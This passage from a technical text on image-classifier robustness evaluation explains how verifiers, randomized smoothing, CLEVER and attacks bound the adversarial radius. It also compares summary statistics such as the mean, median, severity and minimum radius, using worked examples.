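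On 12 small MNIST networks, ordinary binary search took an average of 9,781 seconds per image. Running two queries in parallel cut this to 6,717 seconds, and running eight cut it to 4,433 but used 2.7 times as much processor time as running one. Sixteen were slower than eight because each query had less memory. The lower bounds were the same in every setting.

### The gap that timeouts leave

Suppose a verifier proves that 0.003 is safe, runs out of time at 0.005 and 0.007, and finds a counterexample at 0.009. Bosman and colleagues then report the lower bound, 0.003, and a verification gap of 0.006. On the 12 small networks, failed queries widened the gap in only 61 of 2,301 cases. The problem was much more common on other networks:

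| Network and dataset | Training | Images where failed queries widened the gap | Images with no query solved | Average gap (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | standard | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | adversarial | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | standard | 78.0% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | adversarial | 98.9% | 0% | 0.053 |
| Fully connected, road signs | standard | 62.9% | 0% | 0.010 |
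| Fully connected, road signs | adversarial | 84.6% | 0% | 0.029 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | standard | 39.1% | 21.9% | 0.007 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 50.9% | 47.2% | 0.046 |

The average leaves out images for which the verifier solved no query. The grid itself accounts for a gap of 0.002 on MNIST and about 0.004 on the other datasets. On the hardened CIFAR-10 network, the average gap is almost 12/255, which is larger than the 8/255 perturbation budget researchers usually use to test such networks.

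Adversarial training widened the gap between the lower and upper bounds for all four networks in the table. For the first network, 59 times as many queries timed out after adversarial training. Lower bounds alone could therefore make an adversarially trained network look less robust than it is, so a fair comparison needs to show both bounds for each network.

### How large a network can be

Complete verifiers still work only on networks that are small by current standards. Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition from 2021 to 2023, for all but the first two rows of the table. On a small, adversarially trained residual network for CIFAR-10, the verifier solved no queries for 60% of the images. They say current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of weights.

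Under the ℓ0 norm, a verifier must also consider which pixels change, and a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The verifier in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking these sets one by one. It computes a linear function that never exceeds the correct class's lead. To find the most that five pixels could lower this function, it works out how far each pixel alone could lower it and adds up the five largest amounts. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem by where the changed pixels lie, for example by requiring at least two of them to fall within a particular region. Each case rules out some combinations, so its bound is tighter. When no further split is possible, FocusBranch uses a MIP solver.

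Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons. They allowed five changed pixels and 30 minutes per image on 11 of them. FocusBranch proved the classification robust for 641 of the 740 images with no known counterexample, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. They tried the largest network on only ten images, with three changed pixels. The network classified nine correctly, and FocusBranch proved eight of these robust in an average of 13 minutes. These results don't show how far verifiers can go in other norms.

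An ℓ0 radius is a whole number, so the lower and upper bounds can meet. If a verifier proves that no change of up to five pixels alters the answer, and an attack succeeds with six, the radius is six.

### Searching a grid as a game

Wu and colleagues enclose the radius by a different method, a grid search. They lay a grid over the images around the original and look for the nearest grid point that the network classifies differently. They also assume a known limit on how fast the network's scores can change (a Lipschitz constant). This limits how much the scores can change between neighbouring grid points, so the true radius can be smaller than the distance to the nearest such point by at most a known amount, which shrinks as the grid gets finer.

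This approach treats the search as a game between two players who take turns. One player picks a group of pixels and the other decides how to change them, and for this problem they cooperate to reach a wrong answer with the smallest change. Exploring moves at random (Monte Carlo tree search) gives upper bounds, as an attack does. The path-finding algorithm A\* gives lower bounds by examining the smallest changes first. Once it has ruled out every change below some distance, the nearest failure on the grid must be at least that far away. The bounds move closer together the longer the search runs, and they are valid whenever it stops. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach also scales poorly to large images.

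### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size because it needs only their answers. It turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, with standard deviation σ in every dimension, lets f classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

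R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), if p_A is above one half.

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹ is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.977.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between clouds of noise. Moving the image by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ as well. If δ is short compared with σ, the new cloud largely overlaps the old one, and the vote cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winner's share falls fastest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that worst case the share drops from p_A to

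Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A is all we know about f, and the remaining votes could all go to one rival, no larger radius is possible.

For a deep network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the image shows a cat:

1. The base network classifies 100 noisy copies, and "cat" is the most common answer.
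2. It classifies another 100,000 copies, and 99,000 of them come out as "cat", a share of 0.99.
3. The true p_A could be a little lower than this. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, shows that p_A is at least 0.9890, with an error probability α of 0.001.
4. Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145.

If the limit in step 3 were 0.5 or less, the procedure would abstain and certify nothing. The error probability applies to each image separately, so among 10,000 certified images we should expect at most ten to have too large a radius.

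Using fewer copies lowers the limit. If the classifier labelled 990 of 1,000 copies "cat", the limit would be 0.976 and the certified radius about 0.99. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%.

The number of copies also caps the radius. If all N copies agree, the best lower limit on p_A is α^(1/N). With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.91 for σ = 0.5. Even a classifier that always answers "cat" would get no larger radius, although no perturbation can change its answer. The cap rises very slowly with N, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

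A larger σ also raises the cap, but the noise hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and this smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly. For a radius of 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which certified only 12% of images and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 44%. An image's certified radius therefore depends on σ, and so does the average certified radius (ACR), a common way to compare smoothing methods.

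### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The certified radius of 1.145 applies to the smoothed classifier g. The base network f may change its answer after a perturbation of 0.1, or even get the unperturbed image wrong, as long as it answers "cat" on enough noisy copies. An attack on f therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the radius that the certificate bounds from below. That requires an attack on g. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because smoothing doesn't change any of their answers, and the certified radius equals the true one when p_A is exact.

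Even g is an idealisation, because it is defined by exact probabilities. A working system estimates them by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the image, and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius, and so cannot change g's answer, could still make the vote close enough that the system abstains.

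### CLEVER

CLEVER, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, keeps the original network but gives up the guarantee. It starts from a true lower bound. For a linear classifier, the radius is the correct class's lead divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In a network the gradient varies from place to place, but if its dual norm is never more than L within a distance R of the image, the lead cannot reach zero within

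min(lead / L, R).

The curved two-pixel classifier from the discussion of DeepFool, f = x₁x₂ − 0.1, shows how far this bound can fall below the true radius. At (0.8, 0.5) the lead is 0.3. The ℓ2 length of the gradient at any point equals that point's distance from (0, 0), so within R = 0.25 of (0.8, 0.5) the length is at most 0.943 + 0.25 = 1.193. Dividing 0.3 by 1.193 gives 0.251. The bound is the smaller of this and R, so it is 0.25, while the true radius is 0.370.

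Nobody can compute L for a large network. CLEVER estimates it by measuring the size of the gradient at random points within R, typically in 500 batches of 1,024 points. It takes the largest value from each batch, fits a distribution from extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to these values, and uses the upper end of that distribution as its estimate of L. If the samples miss the steepest places, the estimate is too small and the score too large, so the supposed lower bound can be higher than the true radius.

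Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. If a network first rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels, its answers hardly change, but its output becomes flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the flat regions. Every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and extremely robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions without sudden jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp meets this condition, and random samples will still almost always miss the ramps. Rounding errors inside the computer can have the same effect, and the user gets no warning. Goodfellow stresses that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, so its result doesn't guarantee that smaller perturbations leave the answer unchanged.

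Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for designers who know how their network processes an image. These designers can run the rounding step normally but ignore it when computing gradients. The team tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. With the runner-up class as the target, the mean ℓ2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither masking step raised the score. But Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the masking might be able to remove it. The reply doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't make the estimate a guarantee.

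### Estimating the distance from both sides

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used attacks and CLEVER to bound the radii of 500 CIFAR-10 images from above and below. For the upper bound, they ran two attacks on each image and kept the smaller successful perturbation. One attack was PGD with very small steps, stopped as soon as the answer changed, and they chose the other according to the norm. They tested one network with standard training, one trained on randomly altered and noisy images, and one with adversarial training.

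| Training | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Random alterations | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Standard | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random alterations | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

A score above the attack distance cannot be a valid lower bound, because the attack changed the answer at a smaller distance. The last column therefore gives the minimum share of invalid scores. Other invalid scores may lie between the true radius and the attack distance, where this comparison cannot detect them.

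CLEVER also gave scores that were too low. In ℓ1, the network with standard training had a mean attack distance of 3.66 and a mean score of 0.18, and many images scored zero. Even in ℓ2, the mean score for the adversarially trained network was less than a quarter of the mean attack distance, which leaves the radius very uncertain. The ℓ2 scores took between 18 and 33 hours per network to compute. With only five batches of five points, the calculation took about 15 minutes, but more than a third of the scores for the first two networks were invalid.

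Siedel and colleagues found CLEVER unreliable, especially for the network trained on random alterations. They suggest that this training made the network smooth at the kind of random points CLEVER samples but left steep regions elsewhere that an attack could find. They recommend verification methods with guarantees for a dependable lower bound.

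## The mean, the median and the conditional mean

Researchers usually compare classifiers by their mean or median radius over a validation set. The choice of statistic can change which model ranks as more robust, even if every radius is exact. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) treat robustness around a single image as local and statistics over many radii as one form of global robustness, though they note that the field has no agreed definition of global robustness.

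### Two models with opposite rankings

Suppose two models classify the same ten images, and we know every ℓ2 radius exactly:

| Model | Radii, from smallest to largest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| B | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Each model misclassifies one image, which has a radius of zero. With ten images, the median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth radii. Model B has the higher mean, but model A's median is more than twice model B's.

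Three images contribute 6.0 of B's total of 7.2, and its other seven radii are all 0.3 or less. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can therefore make B wrong on seven images, but A is wrong only on the image it already misclassified. B does better only at large budgets, such as 0.8, where the attacker can make A wrong on all ten images and B on seven.

The mean is the average length of the perturbations an attacker would need to make the model wrong on every image. It also equals the area under the robustness curve. One very large radius can offset several tiny ones, so the mean can be high even when most images are easy to attack. A is clearly the better model for somebody worried about changes too small to notice, and raising one of B's radii from 1.5 to 2.5 would not make B any better for that purpose.

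The median is the budget at which the model is wrong on half of the images. Cinà and colleagues describe it as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed. It depends only on the middle of the list. Suppose model C has the same radii as A but misclassifies the three images whose radii under A are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Its accuracy is 60% instead of 90%, and its mean radius is 0.42 instead of 0.56, but its median is still 0.60.

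Real models can differ in the same way. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced Binary ABS, a classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white, then picks the digit whose learned model best explains the image. Under all the paper's ℓ∞ attacks combined, Binary ABS had a higher median distance than the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, 0.44 compared with 0.34. But when perturbations were limited to 0.3, Binary ABS was wrong on 23% of images and the Madry network on only 12%.

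### DeepFool's normalised average

As described earlier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each perturbation's length by the length of its image before averaging:

normalised average = (1/n) · Σ ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

Here n is the number of test images and r(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for image x. The ImageNet figures given earlier, 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, are such averages. For LeNet on MNIST, the 2015 value was 0.20. The perturbation's Euclidean norm therefore averaged 20% of the image's norm for the digits and less than 0.3% for the photographs. These values are now mainly of historical interest because later attacks find smaller perturbations.

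The division removes the units. If one team stores pixels from 0 to 255 and another from 0 to 1, both lengths differ between the teams by a factor of 255, but the ratio is the same. The division also adjusts for resolution in a limited sense. If we double an image's height and width by repeating each pixel, and enlarge the perturbation in the same way, both ℓ2 lengths double and the ratio doesn't change.

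However, the ratio also depends on how bright the image is. Take a 100-pixel picture with ten white pixels (value 1) on a black background (value 0). Its length is √10, or about 3.2. Its negative has 90 white pixels and a length of √90, or about 9.5. If we give a network the negatives and make it invert them first, every radius stays the same, but this picture's ratio falls to a third.

Dividing each radius by the image's length can change the ranking of two models on the same images, because it gives more weight to images with a small length. Suppose two images have lengths of 5 and 20. A model with radii of 1.0 and 1.0 has a mean radius of 1.0 and a normalised average of 0.125. A second model with radii of 0.5 and 2.0 has a higher mean radius, 1.25, but a lower normalised average, 0.10.

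The division also does not make different tasks comparable. LeNet's 0.20 on MNIST is about 74 times CaffeNet's 0.0027 on ImageNet, but a version of LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.030. Much of the difference probably comes from the images and the number of classes rather than the design of the networks.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues took a different approach in 2016. They fix a budget ε and disregard how far beyond it a radius lies, because they consider an image robust enough once its radius exceeds ε. They then report two numbers:

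- The adversarial frequency is the share of images with a radius of at most ε.
- The adversarial severity is the mean radius of those images only. It is a conditional mean, since it leaves out every image with a radius above ε.

At ε = 0.45, two of model A's radii count, 0 and 0.4. Its frequency is 20% and its severity is 0.4/2 = 0.20. Seven of model B's radii count, and they add up to 1.2. Its frequency is 70% and its severity is 1.2/7, or about 0.17. Model A is better on both measures.

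A smaller severity is worse, because the vulnerable images fail after smaller changes. The name makes this easy to get wrong. When Bastani and colleagues write that a network has "high" severity, they mean the number is low.

Severity can also get worse when a model improves. If A's radius of 0.4 rose to 0.5, that image would no longer count as vulnerable, and the frequency would fall from 20% to 10%. Only the misclassified image would remain in the average, so the severity would fall from 0.20 to 0 even though no image had become easier to attack. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important measure in most cases, and suggest using severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies.

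Their own results, again at an ℓ∞ budget of 20 levels, include a case where the two measures move in opposite directions:

| Network | Training against Bastani's attack | Accuracy | Frequency | Severity (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | none | 99.08% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| LeNet, MNIST | two rounds | 99.23% | 5.03% | 11.7 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | none | 91.31% | 61.5% | 2.82 |
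| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | one round | 90.35% | 59.6% | 3.88 |

LeNet's frequency improved while its severity became slightly worse. The number of vulnerable images in the 10,000-image test set fell from 715 to 503. If the radii of the remaining 503 had not changed, the 212 that left the group would have had an average radius of about 14.1 levels, above the group's original average of 12.4. Moving such images past the budget lowers the group's average, so severity can drop without any image becoming more vulnerable.

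On CIFAR-10 both measures improved, but the trained network still failed on about 60% of images within a budget of 20 levels out of 255. The severity, which is the average change needed on those images, was less than four levels. The frequency alone could not distinguish this network from one whose vulnerable images mostly fail near 20 levels.

We can combine frequency and severity in a single number by replacing every radius above ε with ε and then taking the mean:

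capped mean = frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε.

At ε = 0.45, the capped mean is 0.40 for A and about 0.26 for B. B's higher ordinary mean therefore comes entirely from distances beyond 0.45. Unlike severity, the capped mean never falls when a radius grows, but it still depends on ε.

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) uses the word "severity" differently. It credits the term to Bastani and colleagues, but defines it as the mean distance over all images and presents it as independent of ε. Under this definition, the severity is 0.56 for A and 0.72 for B, so B is now the better model. Severities from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same definition.

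### Why some benchmarks chose the median

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was a competition between image classifiers and attacks, using small photographs in 200 classes. The attacks had access only to a model's answers, with a limit of 1,000 per image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) set out the scoring rules in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. For each image, they took the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found, and a model's score was the median of these sizes. They wanted the score to reflect the expected size of the smallest perturbation, which would suggest a mean, but chose the median to limit the influence of outliers.

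The competition scored attacks the same way. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes an attack that came second in one of the tracks, gives the final attack score as the median distance over 200 images and the five best models. However, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), by the winners of the defence track, reports a mean ℓ2 distance 11.41% above the runner-up's. The margin under the published rules may differ, since a lead in the mean need not be a lead in the median.

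Schott and colleagues also preferred the median. It is robust to outliers, and they found that it summarised most of their distributions well. It also doesn't require choosing a budget in advance, and the choice of budget can favour one model. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, call the median the more natural measure for attacks that look for the smallest perturbation.

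But a median is robust only to errors on a minority of images. Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool overestimates the mean for the Madry network, and it overestimates the median too. Schott and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 perturbation of 9.0 with DeepFool, but 1.4 with all their attacks combined. In 2019 Brendel and colleagues measured 3.24 for this network with the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.15 with a new attack, which starts from an image that the network misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

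A single paper may use both statistics. Schott and colleagues proved lower bounds on the ℓ2 radii for ABS, the version of their classifier that doesn't round pixels, and reported the mean of these bounds, 0.690, to allow comparison with earlier work. For the attacks on ABS they reported a median, 2.3. These figures are not lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, because the mean radius could be above 2.3 and the median radius below 0.690.

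### When an attack finds nothing

If an attack fails on an image, there is no distance to put into the average. Suppose an attack finds the exact radius for nine of model B's images but fails on the one with a radius of 2.5. An evaluator could treat this failure in several ways:

| Treatment of the failure | Mean for B | Median for B |
|---|---|---|
| (True radius of 2.5, for comparison) | 0.72 | 0.25 |
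| Count it as infinite | infinite | 0.25 |
| Leave the image out | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Count it as a large stand-in distance, here 10 | 1.47 | 0.25 |

A single infinite distance makes the mean infinite. Leaving out the image keeps the mean finite but removes B's most robust image, so B's mean falls below A's 0.56. Using a stand-in distance makes the mean depend on a number the evaluator made up. The median stays at 0.25 with either an infinite or a stand-in distance, because the failure's exact distance doesn't matter as long as it falls in the upper half of the list.

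When an attack failed in the 2018 challenge, Brendel and colleagues recorded the distance to a uniform grey image instead, as Rony and colleagues did for their medians. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and if each differs from grey by 0.25, the grey image is 27.7 away in ℓ2. One failure among 500 images would then add about 0.055 to the mean, and three would add about 0.17. The median ℓ2 distance for a standard ImageNet network in the 2019 experiments was only 0.13. The distance to grey isn't always an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, because the classifier has to give the grey image some label, and that label is correct for pictures of that class.

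An early attack on MNIST digits shows how much a few failures can change the mean. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes 270,000 attempts to turn a digit into a chosen wrong class by changing as few pixels as possible. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 4.44% of the pixels over all attempts, but 4.02% over the successful ones. Leaving out fewer than 3% of the attempts lowered the average by almost a tenth. A failed attempt gives no upper bound on the smallest perturbation, so the 4.44% figure isn't a mean of upper bounds.

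Like Rony and colleagues, Croce and Hein leave failures out of their means, which makes attacks hard to compare. They report these means only as additional results. Their main comparison uses robust accuracy at five budgets, where an image on which the attack fails counts as still correctly classified.

The median also has a limit, because it is infinite or undefined if an attack fails on more than half of the images. Schott and colleagues, who count failures as infinite, recorded an infinite ℓ2 median when they attacked the Madry network with a one-step gradient method. An infinite median makes the attack's failures obvious, whereas a mean over the few successes could look ordinary. In 2019 Brendel and colleagues left some table entries blank because an attack had found too few successful perturbations to compute a score.

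### Images the model already gets wrong

Misclassified images cause the opposite problem, since their radius is zero when we measure from the true label. Some evaluators include these zeros, as Schott and colleagues do and as the average certified radius does. Others, including Croce and Hein, leave the images out. The two means are related by

mean over all images = accuracy × mean over correctly classified images.

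For model A, this is 0.56 = 0.9 × 0.62. Leaving out the misclassified image raises A's mean from 0.56 to 0.62 and B's from 0.72 to 0.80. The two models have the same accuracy, so both means rise by the same proportion and the ranking does not change.

The ranking can change when accuracy differs. Model C is identical to A, except that it gets three more images wrong:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean with errors as zero | Mean without errors | Median with errors as zero | Median without errors |
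|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 60% | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

C is never better than A on any image, but it has the higher mean and the higher median once we leave out the errors. The three images C gets wrong are ones that A classifies correctly but with its smallest radii, so leaving them out removes the low values from C's list. This may well happen in practice, because an image close to one model's boundary can easily lie on the wrong side of another's. Leaving out the errors affects the frequency even more. At ε = 0.45, C's frequency is 40% with the errors and 0% without them, so C would look perfectly robust at that budget.

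Counting errors as zero prevents this, but the mean then combines accuracy and distance. A mean of 0.56 could come from a model that is right on 90% of images with an average radius of 0.62, or from one that is right on 70% with an average of 0.80. Reporting accuracy next to the mean lets readers separate the two. Another option is to compare two models only on the images that both classify correctly. A and C have six such images and the same mean on them, 0.70, which correctly indicates that they differ only in accuracy. But a model's mean then depends on which model it is compared with.

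Measuring from the predicted label, as Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Bastani et al. do, gives misclassified images a positive radius. This makes little difference for LeNet on MNIST, which misclassifies only 0.92% of the test images. Counting every misclassified image as vulnerable would raise LeNet's frequency from 7.15% to at most 8.07%.

The treatment of misclassified images matters much more on ImageNet. CaffeNet got 42.6% of the images wrong and GoogLeNet 31.3%, and their normalised averages of 0.0027 and 0.0019 include those images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't give separate averages for correct and wrong answers. If the two groups had the same average within each network, counting errors as zero would lower CaffeNet's figure to about 0.0015 and GoogLeNet's to about 0.0013. CaffeNet's lead would shrink from 42% to 19%.

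## The smallest and the largest radius in the set

Neither the mean nor the median shows how easily an attacker can fool the model on its most vulnerable image. The smallest radius in the validation set does, and Giraudon and colleagues call it worst-case robustness:

worst-case robustness = min r(x), over all images x in the set.

The smallest radius in the set is the largest distance that is safe for every image, since no shorter perturbation can make the model wrong on any of them. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) defines the ℓ2 robustness of a whole network as this minimum.

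### One error makes it zero

A misclassified image has a radius of zero, so a single error makes the minimum zero. Models A and B from the previous section each misclassify one image, so both have a worst-case robustness of 0. Almost all real classifiers make some errors on a large validation set, so the plain minimum can't be used to compare them.

The minimum radius is informative only over correctly classified images. Among those images, it is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks first, as it does by the median.

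But leaving out the misclassified images can raise a model's minimum when it makes more errors, as it can with the mean and the median. Model C, which is A with three more errors, has a minimum of 0.6, higher than A's. On the six images that both models classify correctly, the minimum is 0.6 for each.

Giraudon and colleagues added random noise of increasing ℓ2 length to 300 random CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often a standard network was wrong. No noise level was safe for all 300, but a safe range appeared once they removed the few hardest images, those with the highest loss (the error measure used in training). The network probably misclassified some of the 300 even without noise, which alone would explain why no level was safe. Random noise is much weaker than an attack, so the safe range is not a lower bound on the radii.

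The smallest radius can also rank networks differently from the median. Bosman and colleagues found no clear relationship between the minimum and median radius on 12 small MNIST networks, using up to 100 correctly classified training images for each. The network "relu_4_1024" had the highest median of the 12, but about seven fragile images gave it a lower minimum than the network "net". At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.012, net was still right on all its images, while relu_4_1024 was right on 93%. At 0.04, net was right on only 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

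### Bounding the smallest radius

We can narrow down the smallest radius in the set without computing the radius of every image. If an attack changes the classifier's answer on one image with a perturbation of size 0.10, the smallest radius is at most 0.10. If a verifier then proves that no perturbation of size up to 0.09 changes the answer on any image, the smallest radius lies between 0.09 and 0.10.

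However, the lower bound for the whole set is the smallest one the verifier gives for any image, so it is zero if the verifier fails at every budget for even one image. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier, the verifier failed at every budget for 47.2% of the images.

Each certificate from randomized smoothing has its own chance of being wrong, and a wrong one could belong to the most vulnerable image. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 certificates are correct, we can divide the error probability of 0.001 by 10,000. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 1.145 to about 1.13 in the earlier cat example.

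### Larger sets have more extreme radii

Adding images to a validation set can lower the smallest radius but never raise it. To see how fast it falls, suppose the radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One radius exceeds t with probability 1 − t, so all n exceed t with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. The expected minimum is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ (1 − t)ⁿ dt = 1/(n + 1).

If the radii are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected smallest radius is about 0.0099 with 100 images and about 0.0001 with 10,000. Judged by its smallest radius, the same model would look about a hundred times less robust on the larger set.

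The smallest radius falls more slowly if very small radii are rare. Bosman and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve, was consistent with their data for 11 of the 12 networks. The table uses a made-up log-normal example with a median of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. Its log-normal columns give typical values for the smallest and largest radii, calculated as the radii that cut off a share of 1/(n + 1) at each end of the distribution.

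| Images | Expected smallest radius, even spread | Typical smallest radius, log-normal | Typical largest radius, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.011 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.32 |

In the log-normal example, the smallest radius only halves when the set grows from 100 to 10,000 images. We can't tell from 100 images which pattern a network will follow on 10,000. The test that Bosman and colleagues used measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, so it is not very sensitive to the lowest 1% of radii, where the minimum of a larger set would fall.

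### What the smallest radius implies for new images

The minimum over a set is not a guarantee for images outside it, but it does limit how many of them can be worse. Suppose the n images are independent draws from a population, such as all the pictures a model will meet in use. Let t be the radius below which a share p of the population lies. The smallest of the n radii is above t only if none of the n images comes from that share, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

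p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In at least 95% of such samples, then, the smallest radius m is no larger than t. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the population has a radius below m.

Drug-safety researchers use the same rule. If none of n patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its rate is 3/n, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

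The rule needs no assumption about how the radii are distributed. With 100 images, up to 3% of the population may lie below m, and with 10,000 images, only 0.03%. A larger set tends to give a smaller minimum but a tighter limit on the share of the population below it, so comparing minima from sets of different sizes is misleading. Very small sets need the exact formula. Models A and B each have nine correctly classified images, so up to 28% of the images that A would classify correctly may have a radius below 0.4, and up to 28% of those that B would classify correctly may have a radius below 0.1.

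The radii also have to be exact or lower bounds. If they come from an attack, the 3/n limit applies to the distances the attack would find on new images, and the true radii could be smaller.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this idea to account for the network's confidence, measured as the softmax probability of the chosen class. For each confidence level, they take the smallest radius among sampled images with at least that confidence. They prove an upper bound on what share of the population's images with at least that confidence have a smaller radius. The bound holds for all confidence levels at once, except very high ones that too few sampled images reach.

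In their experiments with PGD, the limit was 1%, with 99% confidence, and each run needed 989,534 images. Part of their proof shows that, with a 0.5% chance of error, at most 0.01% of the whole population has both a confident enough prediction and a radius below the smallest in the set. For a single minimum over all images, the simpler argument above would need only about 53,000 images to reach that 0.01% limit. With a verifier that gives lower bounds, they accepted a limit of 5% and used 31,635 images per run.

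No standard validation set has a million images, so Blohm and colleagues made extra images by adding noise to existing validation images. The noisy images are not independent draws from the population, but the guarantees still held on separate test images in 211 of 230 runs, covering 40 networks. In one run with a CIFAR-10 network of 9.5 million weights, five of the 10,000 test images had a radius below the predicted minimum.

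They also worked out how much a mismatch between the sample and the population weakens the guarantee. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any group of images. The limit of 1%, which is 0.0001/0.01, then becomes

(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ).

If Λ is 0.001, the limit rises to 12%. If Λ is 0.005, the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The simpler rule is less sensitive to Λ because it only adds Λ to 3/n. With 10,000 images and a Λ of 0.001, its limit rises from 0.03% to 0.13%. Few evaluators could show that their validation set matches real use even this closely.

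### A low percentile is steadier

A low percentile describes the most vulnerable images but, unlike the smallest radius, doesn't depend on just one of them. For example, 1% of images have a radius below the first percentile. With 10,000 images, the first percentile is roughly the 100th smallest radius, so removing the most vulnerable image only moves it to the next larger radius.

If the radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first percentile is about 0.01 for both 100 and 10,000 images. Adding images makes the estimate of the first percentile more precise, but it also lowers the expected minimum. With 10,000 images, the minimum typically varies between samples by about 100% of its expected value, while the first percentile, which is the 100th smallest radius, varies by about 10%.

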